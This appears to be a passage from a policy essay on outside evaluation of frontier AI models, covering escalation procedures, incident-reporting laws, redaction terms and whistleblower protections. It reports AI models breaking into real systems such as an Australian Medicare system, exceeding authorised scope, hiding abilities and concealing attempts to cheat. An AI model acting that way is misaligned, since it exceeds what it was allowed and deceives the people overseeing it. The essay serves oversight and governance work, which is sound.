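The objection is much weaker for the information that developers most often leave out. An attacker gains almost nothing from the temperature, the number of attempts or the name of the checkpoint. Publishing them does not reveal any test questions either. A developer that withholds such details should have to explain the specific harm that each one could cause, and someone other than the developer should decide whether the explanation is good enough. (Who settles disputes over redaction in a published report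 is a separate matter.)

Government evaluators already test unreleased models in classified settings, so it is hard to accept a developer's argument that certain evidence is too dangerous to show to anyone outside the company. If no outsider can examine the evidence, the rule for restricted claims should apply, and the developer should not be able to use the result to justify a release.

This rule should apply only to reassuring results. An evaluator who finds a serious danger may also be unable to publish the evidence, but ignoring the warning for that reason could be disastrous. The evaluation body should arrange a confidential check quickly and treat the danger as real until it has the result.

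## What should happen when an evaluation finds a danger?

Even a quick confidential check can take a day or two. Meanwhile, somebody has to decide whether the developer's staff may keep using the model and whether to keep the release date. An escalation procedure settles these decisions in advance. Several laws contain parts of one, but most apply only after something has gone wrong in the real world, so they are of little help to an evaluator who finds a danger before release.

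### From the first warning to closure

Suppose the model in the invented break-in test takes over a practice network that the developer had said was beyond it. The procedure should start automatically, because the access agreement lists this result as a trigger. The list might also include an attempt to leave the test environment, signs that the model is hiding what it can do, and evidence that staff skipped a required safety step. Without a list, the two sides would first have to argue whether the result was serious enough to discuss, and a developer close to release would have good reason to prolong the argument. The evaluator also needs a general right to raise alarming findings that nobody thought to list.

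The next step is a quick check for obvious mistakes, such as a faulty scoring script or an answer that someone left inside the test environment. A person who didn't run the test reads the transcript and, if there is time, repeats the attempt. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and most findings that reach this stage would fit at least one of these descriptions. Without this check, the people who receive the findings would get so many false alarms that they might start ignoring them. But a check with no time limit could delay the warning, so the finding should go forward after 24 hours even if it is still unconfirmed.

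The evaluator also gives the finding a severity class, which sets the pace of everything that follows. If all findings got the same treatment, a gap in the paperwork would compete for attention with a model that had reached a real company's network. The developer can contest the class, but the class should stand until someone neutral changes it. An agreement might use classes like these:

| Class | Example | Developer hears within | Measures until the matter is settled | Written reply within |
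|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The model has reached a real system | One hour, without waiting for the check | Stop the run, cut off the network, warn anyone affected | 24 hours |
| Serious | The model crosses a danger threshold or hides its abilities | 24 hours | Postpone the release and limit internal use | Five days |
| Limited | A filter fails in a rare case | Five days | None, unless the evaluator gives a reason | 20 days |

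The numbers are illustrative, but an agreement needs specific time limits because "promptly" can mean an hour to the evaluator and a month to the developer. Each time limit should run from when the evaluator first sees the result. If it ran only from when both sides accepted the finding, the developer could keep it from starting by refusing to accept.

The message has to go to a named person with the authority to halt work. In a shared inbox, everyone can assume that someone else has dealt with it. A good candidate is the senior executive whom signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, make responsible for monitoring how the company manages severe risks. Except in smaller companies, this executive may not also run research or product development. A head of product who received the warning alone would be judging a threat to their own launch. The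 board committee and the evaluation body should get copies at the same time. It's also sensible to name deputies, just as New York will require large developers to register a first, second and third contact with the state.

The agreement has to specify who may order interim measures, or the model will stay in use while people discuss what to do. The evaluator can stop its own test, and the executive can suspend the developer's internal use. The evaluation body should be able to postpone the release briefly, perhaps for five working days, and extend the delay only if it gives written reasons. Measures that expire automatically are easier for a developer to accept, since a false alarm delays it by days rather than months.

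The developer's reply should state whether it accepts the finding, what it has done, and what it will do and by when. If it disagrees, it should supply its evidence. Unless the developer has to reply, an evaluator can't tell whether it is working on the problem or ignoring it. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) already requires large developers to send monthly updates to safety staff who report a danger through an anonymous internal channel, but it gives outside evaluators no such right.

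If the developer's reply is late or inadequate, the evaluator needs to be able to report the problem to someone else. Under guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, for example, national authorities should inform the agency when a company it certifies has not properly addressed a reported problem. They don't have to wait for another accident. In frontier AI, the evaluator could go first to the developer's board committee and then, after a fixed number of days, to a regulator. The White House Accord provides for escalation only as far as the board.

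Public notice lets customers protect themselves and lets other developers look for the same weakness. It may have to wait for a repair, but the agreement should set a deadline for it, because a developer could otherwise delay the repair to postpone the notice.

Before a case is closed, someone other than the developer should rerun the failed test and record what would reopen it. Under the Code, a serious incident counts as "resolved" once the developer has adopted corrective measures, and nobody else has to confirm that they work. The developer can therefore stop its regular updates after announcing a repair that later proves ineffective.

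### Most legal routes wait for harm

Few of these steps exist in law. The table compares four official routes with a voluntary one proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025).

| Route | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Can an outside evaluator start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | A serious incident that the model caused or probably caused | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Only indirectly, by alerting the developer or the AI Office |
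| AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | AI Office | None | No, but it could try to persuade panel members |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, as a member of the public, but the state need not review the report |
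| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same kind of incident as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, with the same limitation as in California |
| Flaw disclosure (Longpre and colleagues) | A flaw in a general-purpose AI system | The developer and others whom the flaw may affect | None in law | Yes |

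The successful break-in would not trigger either state law. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them are tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and losing control of the model, but only if death or injury results. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. None of these can happen on a practice network.

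The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the definition excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer therefore doesn't have to report deception found by a test built to look for it, but may have to report the same deception within 15 days if it occurs during a hacking exercise. The exception makes sense for staged behaviour that reveals little about ordinary use, but it also exempts some of the most informative findings an evaluator can make.

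New York uses the same definition but sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's law. The reporting period also begins at a different point in each state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points to New York's standard of "reasonable belief". Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the act, the 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. In California the period runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue that an internal investigation had not yet discovered anything.

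Both states also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The government could learn this way about a danger that has harmed no one, but the finding could be three months old by then, and it would arrive as the developer's own summary.

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports include near misses only as background to an actual incident, when the developer has noticed a related pattern.

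An evaluator can still make use of the Code's deadlines, which run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. If the evaluator has found a real incident in its logs, a dated letter to the developer fixes that day and would make it hard for the developer to claim later that it had not known.

Companies that have not signed the Code have no such timetable. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and that the Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty. Non-signatories must report "without undue delay", which they would probably interpret as allowing them plenty of time.

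Article 90 is the only official route in the table that clearly fits a dangerous test result. Titled *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, it allows the Commission's panel of experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk. The alert must give the facts and reasons, and according to ai-act-law.eu the panel may include information it has gathered on its own initiative. That information could include an evaluator's report.

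Getting an alert adopted is difficult. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members to vote for it, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. According to EUR-Lex, this is because an alert can have serious implications for the developer. This rule is a fair protection against rash accusations, but briefing 31 people could take too long when a release is a few weeks away. Even if the panel adopts an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to investigate, but Article 90 does not oblige it to do so or to answer the panel by any date.

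The flaw-disclosure proposal by Longpre and colleagues is much easier to use. It borrows from computer security, where companies have long invited strangers to report vulnerabilities. They want a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at each developer with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure that passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect. Sharing reports is important because the same trick often works on several companies' models. The proposal gives evaluators a place to send reports and a format for writing them, but it can't force a developer to act on them. The shared infrastructure would also have to limit carefully who sees the details of the most dangerous findings.

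### The Medicare case, day by day

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The due dates depend heavily on the exact day in August, so the table gives them for the first and last days of the month.

| Deadline | Due if aware on 1 August | Due if aware on 31 August | Would it have applied? |
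|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California and New York, imminent danger to life) | 2 August | 1 September | Only for a critical safety incident with lives at risk, and not yet in New York |
| 2 days (EU Code, critical infrastructure) | 3 August | 2 September | Only if the access caused serious and irreversible disruption |
| 72 hours (New York) | 4 August | 3 September | No, the act was not yet in force |
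| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 6 August | 5 September | Possibly; it is the closest fit |
| 10 days (EU Code, death) | 11 August | 10 September | Only if someone had died |
| 15 days (EU Code, other serious harm; California) | 16 August | 15 September | Probably not |

OpenAI's notice to the government on 10 September was late under the five-day standard, whichever day in August the company learned of the access. It met the 15-day standard only if the company found out on 26 August or later. If the company already knew on 1 August, it took 40 days to give notice.

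OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the case to anyone listed in the table. California's definition would cover access to a health insurance system only if someone died or was injured, the damage was enormous, or the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. New York's act uses the same definition, so it probably would not have covered the case even if it had been in force.

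The EU position is less clear. OpenAI has signed the Code, which covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its reporting commitment is not limited to incidents with victims in Europe. On that reading, OpenAI owed the AI Office a report if the breach was serious. But if the model was still in testing, the Commission would have to rely on its disputed argument about escapes that affect the EU market, and a break-in far from Europe would be weak support for that argument.

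Full compliance with these rules might not have helped Australia, because none of them requires the developer to tell the victim. California's law lets the state pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the US federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office will be able to share them with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. An access agreement should therefore require the developer to warn the owner of an affected system directly, within a day of discovering the access. Anthropic came fairly close to this standard in July, when it notified the organisations its models had broken into, about three days after it found the incidents.

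Reporting deadlines that start when a company learns of a problem also can't shorten the longest part of the delay. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew about the access. Such deadlines may even reward a company for not looking. An escalation procedure should therefore require developers to search for problems, for example by reviewing all network connections from their test environments every week. With a weekly review and a 24-hour warning, Australia could have heard about the access by the end of June.

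### Can a finding stop a release?

A finding may change nothing even if it reaches the right person on time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own frameworks let the developer decide whether the risk remaining after new safeguards is acceptable. Three decisions from 2026 show how much the outcome can vary.

According to Reuters, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability, and paused internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls. Interim measures should begin before a danger is confirmed, as they did here, because waiting for certainty would have left the model in use under the old controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. It still released the model, but with restrictions. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected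 customers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A bad result can evidently stop a commercially important launch, but OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself. No outside evaluator had the power to prevent OpenAI from releasing the model.

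Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for severe risks. The old version had promised a pause in development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company might let a less careful one take the lead. But the change also means that the same alarming result could stop development one month and not the next, depending on the size of Anthropic's lead, which an evaluator has no way to measure.

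California's SB 53 makes such promises only partly binding. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that receives a worrying result could therefore lower its standard and then release the model. An access agreement can prevent this by holding the developer to the framework that was in force when the test began.

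A serious finding should postpone the release until the case is closed, unless the developer's board overrides it. To do so, the board would have to sign a written explanation and send it to the evaluation body and, where there is one, the regulator. This keeps the decision with the people legally responsible for the company, but requires them to make it explicitly. Evaluators should not have an unlimited veto, because they see only part of the company and don't bear the consequences of a wrong decision.

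### False alarms and the cost of waiting

Some alarming findings will be wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 tested models have a dangerous ability, and that a test flags 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, so a rule that withdrew every flagged model would be wrong about 73% of the time.

If a quick check confirms 90% of the real alarms and clears 80% of the false ones, about 16 real and 10 false alarms remain, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to 62%. The check also wrongly clears about two dangerous models, so the evaluator should keep a record of cleared cases and return to them if another warning appears.

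The more a measure costs, the surer the evaluator needs to be that the danger is real. If a measure would reliably prevent the harm, it is worth taking when the probability of danger is greater than the measure's cost divided by the cost of the harm. Suppose the harm would cost $100 million. A short postponement that costs $10 million makes sense above a 10% chance of danger, so the first alarm, at 27%, is enough to justify it. Cancelling the release at a cost of $50 million makes sense only above 50%, so that decision should wait for the check. Nobody can estimate these costs precisely, and some harms are too large for this kind of accounting. Still, the calculation supports starting with cheap, reversible measures and saving the expensive ones for confirmed findings.

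The same reasoning favours early reports to regulators, even though companies like to understand an incident before they report it, partly because a mistaken report could embarrass them. All three sets of incident rules allow a first report to be incomplete, so developers don't have to wait for a full explanation. Under the Code, they provide information "to the best of their knowledge" and can analyse the causes later, while California and New York accept amended reports.

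Fear of punishment is a harder problem, because a company that expects a fine may decide that an incident is not serious enough to report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The firm also says the Commission wants early preparation because information about the lead-up to an incident is easily lost or overwritten. A company that hesitates for a month can lose the records that would have shown whether the alarm was false.

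Evidence from the attack on Hugging Face makes delay look even riskier. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* describes a brief in which a UN-backed scientific panel found that OpenAI's agents had concealed their attempts to cheat. If a model hides some of its actions, the first visible sign of danger may come late, leaving the evaluator less time to respond than it appears.

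### A public register of incidents

Companies learn little from one another's procedures, even well-run ones, if the reports stay secret. Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records laws. Each state will instead publish anonymised, combined information once a year. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's will follow a year later. If California's emergency office reviews an incident just after one report, the public could wait almost a year for the next, and would still not learn which company was involved.

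In an October 2026 letter, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a more open system. According to Infostart, they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for a body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of significant safety incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate frontier models from outside networks at first and place them under independent supervision.

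Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes, not an existential risk from AI. He may be right about many of them, since a misunderstanding over an internet connection played a large part in Anthropic's break-ins. But his argument weakens the case for the letter's alarm more than the case for a register, because other companies can fix engineering mistakes once they hear about them.

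Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission responded that the AI Act can deal with the risks from uncontrolled AI systems. The Act gives the Commission a way to collect reports, but the Medicare case fits it poorly. The Code's reporting commitment requires developers to send reports to authorities, but not to publish them. An international register could cover such a case wherever the victim was.

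The register's value would depend heavily on what counts as "significant". California's definition would probably have excluded the Medicare access and most of the other known incidents of 2026. The register should also accept near misses and confirmed dangerous results from evaluations, with technical details removed, and let evaluators submit them without going through the developer. Governments may also need to receive a confirmed result before the public does. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pointed to calls for an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". To do that, the institution would need to hear from evaluators that a threshold has been crossed, early enough for the release to be delayed.

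## Who decides what evaluators may publish, and who protects those who speak?

Evaluators can't give early warnings if their contracts stop them from describing what they found. They also depend on the developer's employees, who often know where the problems are but may lose their jobs if the company decides they said too much. Developers have written most of the rules about what both groups may say.

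### Four kinds of control over a report

Suppose the evaluator in the invented break-in test wants to publish two findings. The model took over the practice network, and an engineer said that the company had switched off its monitoring for a week. What the public learns depends on which powers the contract gives the developer:

- **Approval of the whole text:** The developer can block the report or demand changes to any part of it, including the conclusion.
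- **Redaction by category:** The developer can remove only listed kinds of information, such as customer data. It might remove technical details of the break-in, but not the fact that it succeeded.
- **Comment without a veto:** The developer reads a draft and points out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to change.
- **Attestation:** The evaluator can publish what the engineer said only if the developer formally confirms it.

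A broad redaction category can give the developer almost as much power over a report as the right to approve it. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" means everything the developer has not already published, nearly every finding would need the developer's consent.

### What the companies wanted and what they agreed to

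In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

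Anthropic replied that the Reuters account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. That right amounts to a veto over new firms' reports, so the reply confirms part of the Reuters account. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

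The table compares the terms that followed with those of METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report*. The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI terms come from Zvi. The *Frontier Risk Report* terms come from METR's post, as relayed in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, and from URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary.

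| Arrangement | Who approves the report | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anything, by refusing approval | No announced right |
| Anthropic, middle tier | The evaluator | Redacted material | Can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | METR | Narrowly defined redactions | Can publicly question redactions without revealing the material |
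| OpenAI and Apollo | Apollo, subject to redactions | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; staff statements that OpenAI won't confirm | Can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Not announced | Results about models used only inside OpenAI | Not announced |
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | METR, after companies saw a draft for about a week | Non-public evidence that a company did not approve | Can say whether missing information was important |

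Anthropic's veto over what new evaluators publish has a sensible purpose, because an evaluator who doesn't know the company's systems could reveal a secret by accident. But a right to redact would prevent that without giving Anthropic power over the conclusions. The veto also puts SecureBio in an awkward position, because the review it is writing needs Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic will afterwards consider whether to give it wider access and publication rights.

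Apollo has better terms than SecureBio. It will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, the terms that Zvi quotes let OpenAI "request" redactions without specifying who decides if Apollo objects. OpenAI also approves each member of the research team in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

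The attestation rule, the most unusual of Apollo's terms, protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees. In the invented case, Apollo could still publish the engineer's claim if the monitoring records showed a week-long gap, because the rule allows findings that Apollo can establish independently. Without such records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, which could reveal the engineer's identity. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule therefore works better when evaluators can check the records themselves than when an employee is the only source.

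Transluce's limit could hide a more immediate danger. A developer may use an internal model for months before releasing anything similar, and outsiders would not hear what Transluce had found. The *Frontier Risk Report* shows a possible compromise. METR gave each of the four companies a private report and published its general conclusions about their internal models. That protected secrets, but readers can't tell how any one company performed.

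### When is a redaction justified?

The *Frontier Risk Report* begins with METR's statement that, except where noted, no company's additional redactions removed information important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the statement is much more useful than unexplained redactions because it tells them whether the hidden material matters.

METR examined redactions in more detail when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had the unredacted text, so it could compare what Anthropic had removed with the reasons Anthropic gave. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies four criteria:

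1. **Scope:** What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** Does METR agree with the reasons stated in public?
3. **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality:** Do any of the redactions bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had made five redactions. It said four protected intellectual property, and METR accepted that label, although one of those passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic made the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would also have cited operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic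 could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

This is a fairly strong endorsement, but it applies only to visible gaps. Anthropic also told METR things privately that it left out of its report, and METR did not assess whether those omissions were appropriate. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and Anthropic had found methodological problems in an experiment on covert sabotage. Readers know about both only because METR mentioned them in its review. A developer that wants to hide something can leave it out of the report instead of redacting it, so evaluators should apply the four criteria to omissions too.

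In 2025, Anthropic invited METR to comment publicly on the redactions it planned for its pilot sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one resulting change. Anthropic had removed evidence about how much more capable its newer models were, which METR considered especially important for its conclusions. METR recommended adding a summary, and in the final version Anthropic stated what kind of estimate it had shared. METR could publish its questions from a checklist of key assumptions, but not Anthropic's answers.

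Redactions mattered far more in November 2026, when METR published its investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly about 1.3 to three times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. It acknowledged that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the process.

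On the fourth criterion, that redaction is much more serious than any of the five in the Opus 4.6 report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, lists what Anthropic can redact under the October arrangement: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. An analysis of bottlenecks does not obviously fit any of these categories, although METR may have done that work under different terms.

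When a redaction is this important, the evaluator should at least be able to say whether the hidden evidence made them more or less worried. Saying so would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. A government evaluator could also read the full version and publicly confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Good publication terms are of little use if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The article also reported an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

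The three researchers published their account a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

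Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' open letter, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

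OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter". They insisted that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said the company generally keeps individual employment matters private.

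The public still doesn't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or which rule each allegedly broke. No independent party has established whether their warnings played a part in the decision. OpenAI may have evidence it can't properly publish, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their own version believed. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator something the evaluator needed.

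The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. That is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute. But Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and if he could lose it without a written explanation, a cautious colleague would reasonably say as little as possible.

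OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo names the people who may talk freely, so employees at least know whether they are allowed to. Boise State Public Radio reports that the company also has a process for giving evaluators official statements on things they have learned informally. Neither measure protects an employee who tells an evaluator something that OpenAI would rather keep quiet. A better agreement would state in writing what staff may share and forbid the company from punishing anyone who stays within those limits in good faith. It would also require an independent person to review the evidence before the company dismissed anyone it believed had exceeded them.

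### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use a contract to stop these employees from disclosing a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against them if they do. The protection applies only to disclosures made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

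METR and Apollo are not on that list. SB 53 would protect an engineer who reported a danger to the attorney general, but not one who reported it to Apollo. The reason for Korbak's dismissal is therefore legally important. If OpenAI dismissed him for his contacts with METR, SB 53 probably doesn't help him. If it dismissed him for his internal warnings, the law might apply, provided the warnings described a serious enough danger and went to someone with the necessary authority. An employee who shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal has a strong position, because the developer must then prove that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons.

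SB 53's protection does not cover outside evaluators, because they are not the developer's employees. They may be better protected in the EU, where the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a violation through their work, including the self-employed and people who work for contractors. An evaluator could therefore report a violation to the authorities despite a confidentiality agreement, if the report was necessary to reveal it.

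That protection has limits too. A dangerous test result is not necessarily a violation of the AI Act, and it is uncertain how far the directive would help an American evaluator in a San Francisco office. The directive is also of little use for a quick public warning, because a whistleblower who has reported to an authority must normally give it three months to respond before going public, unless the public is in imminent danger or another exception applies. Many models are released less than three months after they are evaluated. A private conversation between an employee and an evaluator fits neither law well, since an evaluator is not a public authority and the conversation is not a public disclosure.

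Researchers have asked for stronger protection for years. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop agreed that outside evaluators needed more legal and technical protection. The EU's Code of Practice has since introduced a promise not to retaliate against some testers of released models, but evaluators who work inside developers still depend mainly on their contracts for protection.

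Those contracts can also hide whether anyone has complained. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the evidence behind it. Evaluators should ask this question, but they shouldn't rely on the company under review for the answer. They should be able to directly ask the person who receives such complaints, without learning who made them.

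### The evaluators' own conditions

The evaluators set out what they wanted on 18 September, before most of these agreements existed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that more than 200 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks frontier AI companies to accept at least five conditions:

1. **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
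2. **Different viewpoints:** Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
3. **Transparency:** Evaluators may disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and may speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
4. **Protection from retaliation:** Developers do not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by putting their funding at risk.
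5. **Access:** Evaluators get what the developer's own senior risk assessors get, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, but only through a "time-limited" process, which would stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely. The letter does not say who settles a dispute or whether the developer must ever restore the redacted text. "Critical interests in intellectual property" is also a broad category, although evaluators could argue that a particular interest is not "critical".

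METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to these conditions, but SecureBio's do not because it lacks editorial control. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also falls short, because it limits what Transluce can publish, which models it can see and whom it can interview. Yet Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and its chief executive signed the letter. The signatories signed in a personal capacity, and Transluce may reasonably have decided that partial access was better than none. But if the organisation leading the campaign can't get its own minimum terms, smaller evaluators probably won't either.

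The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard, as an example of more detailed terms. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to 4 December 2025. It includes a checklist that evaluators publish with their results so readers can see which conditions the evaluation met. Its benchmark of 20 business days for access also strengthened SecureBio's complaint about the time it had with Astra.

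AEF-1 addresses evaluators' independence by prohibiting some conflicts of interest and calling for disclosure of others. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 covers whether the evaluator "clearly disclosed" lesser conflicts, such as equity stakes held by competitors or people working on the evaluation who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. AEF-1 is less strict about payment than METR's own policy. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, while section 2.2 would allow a fee that did not give the developer control.

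### Does AEF-1 leave out the most common conflicts?

Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made the most detailed criticism of AEF-1 in two blog posts about it and the Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 28 November, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities fund evaluators who call themselves independent, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect oil companies if its money came from a charity tied to the oil industry.

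People involved in AEF-1 responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to the standard. He replied on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which compares the standard's wording with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science. No published reply to this second post had appeared by early December.

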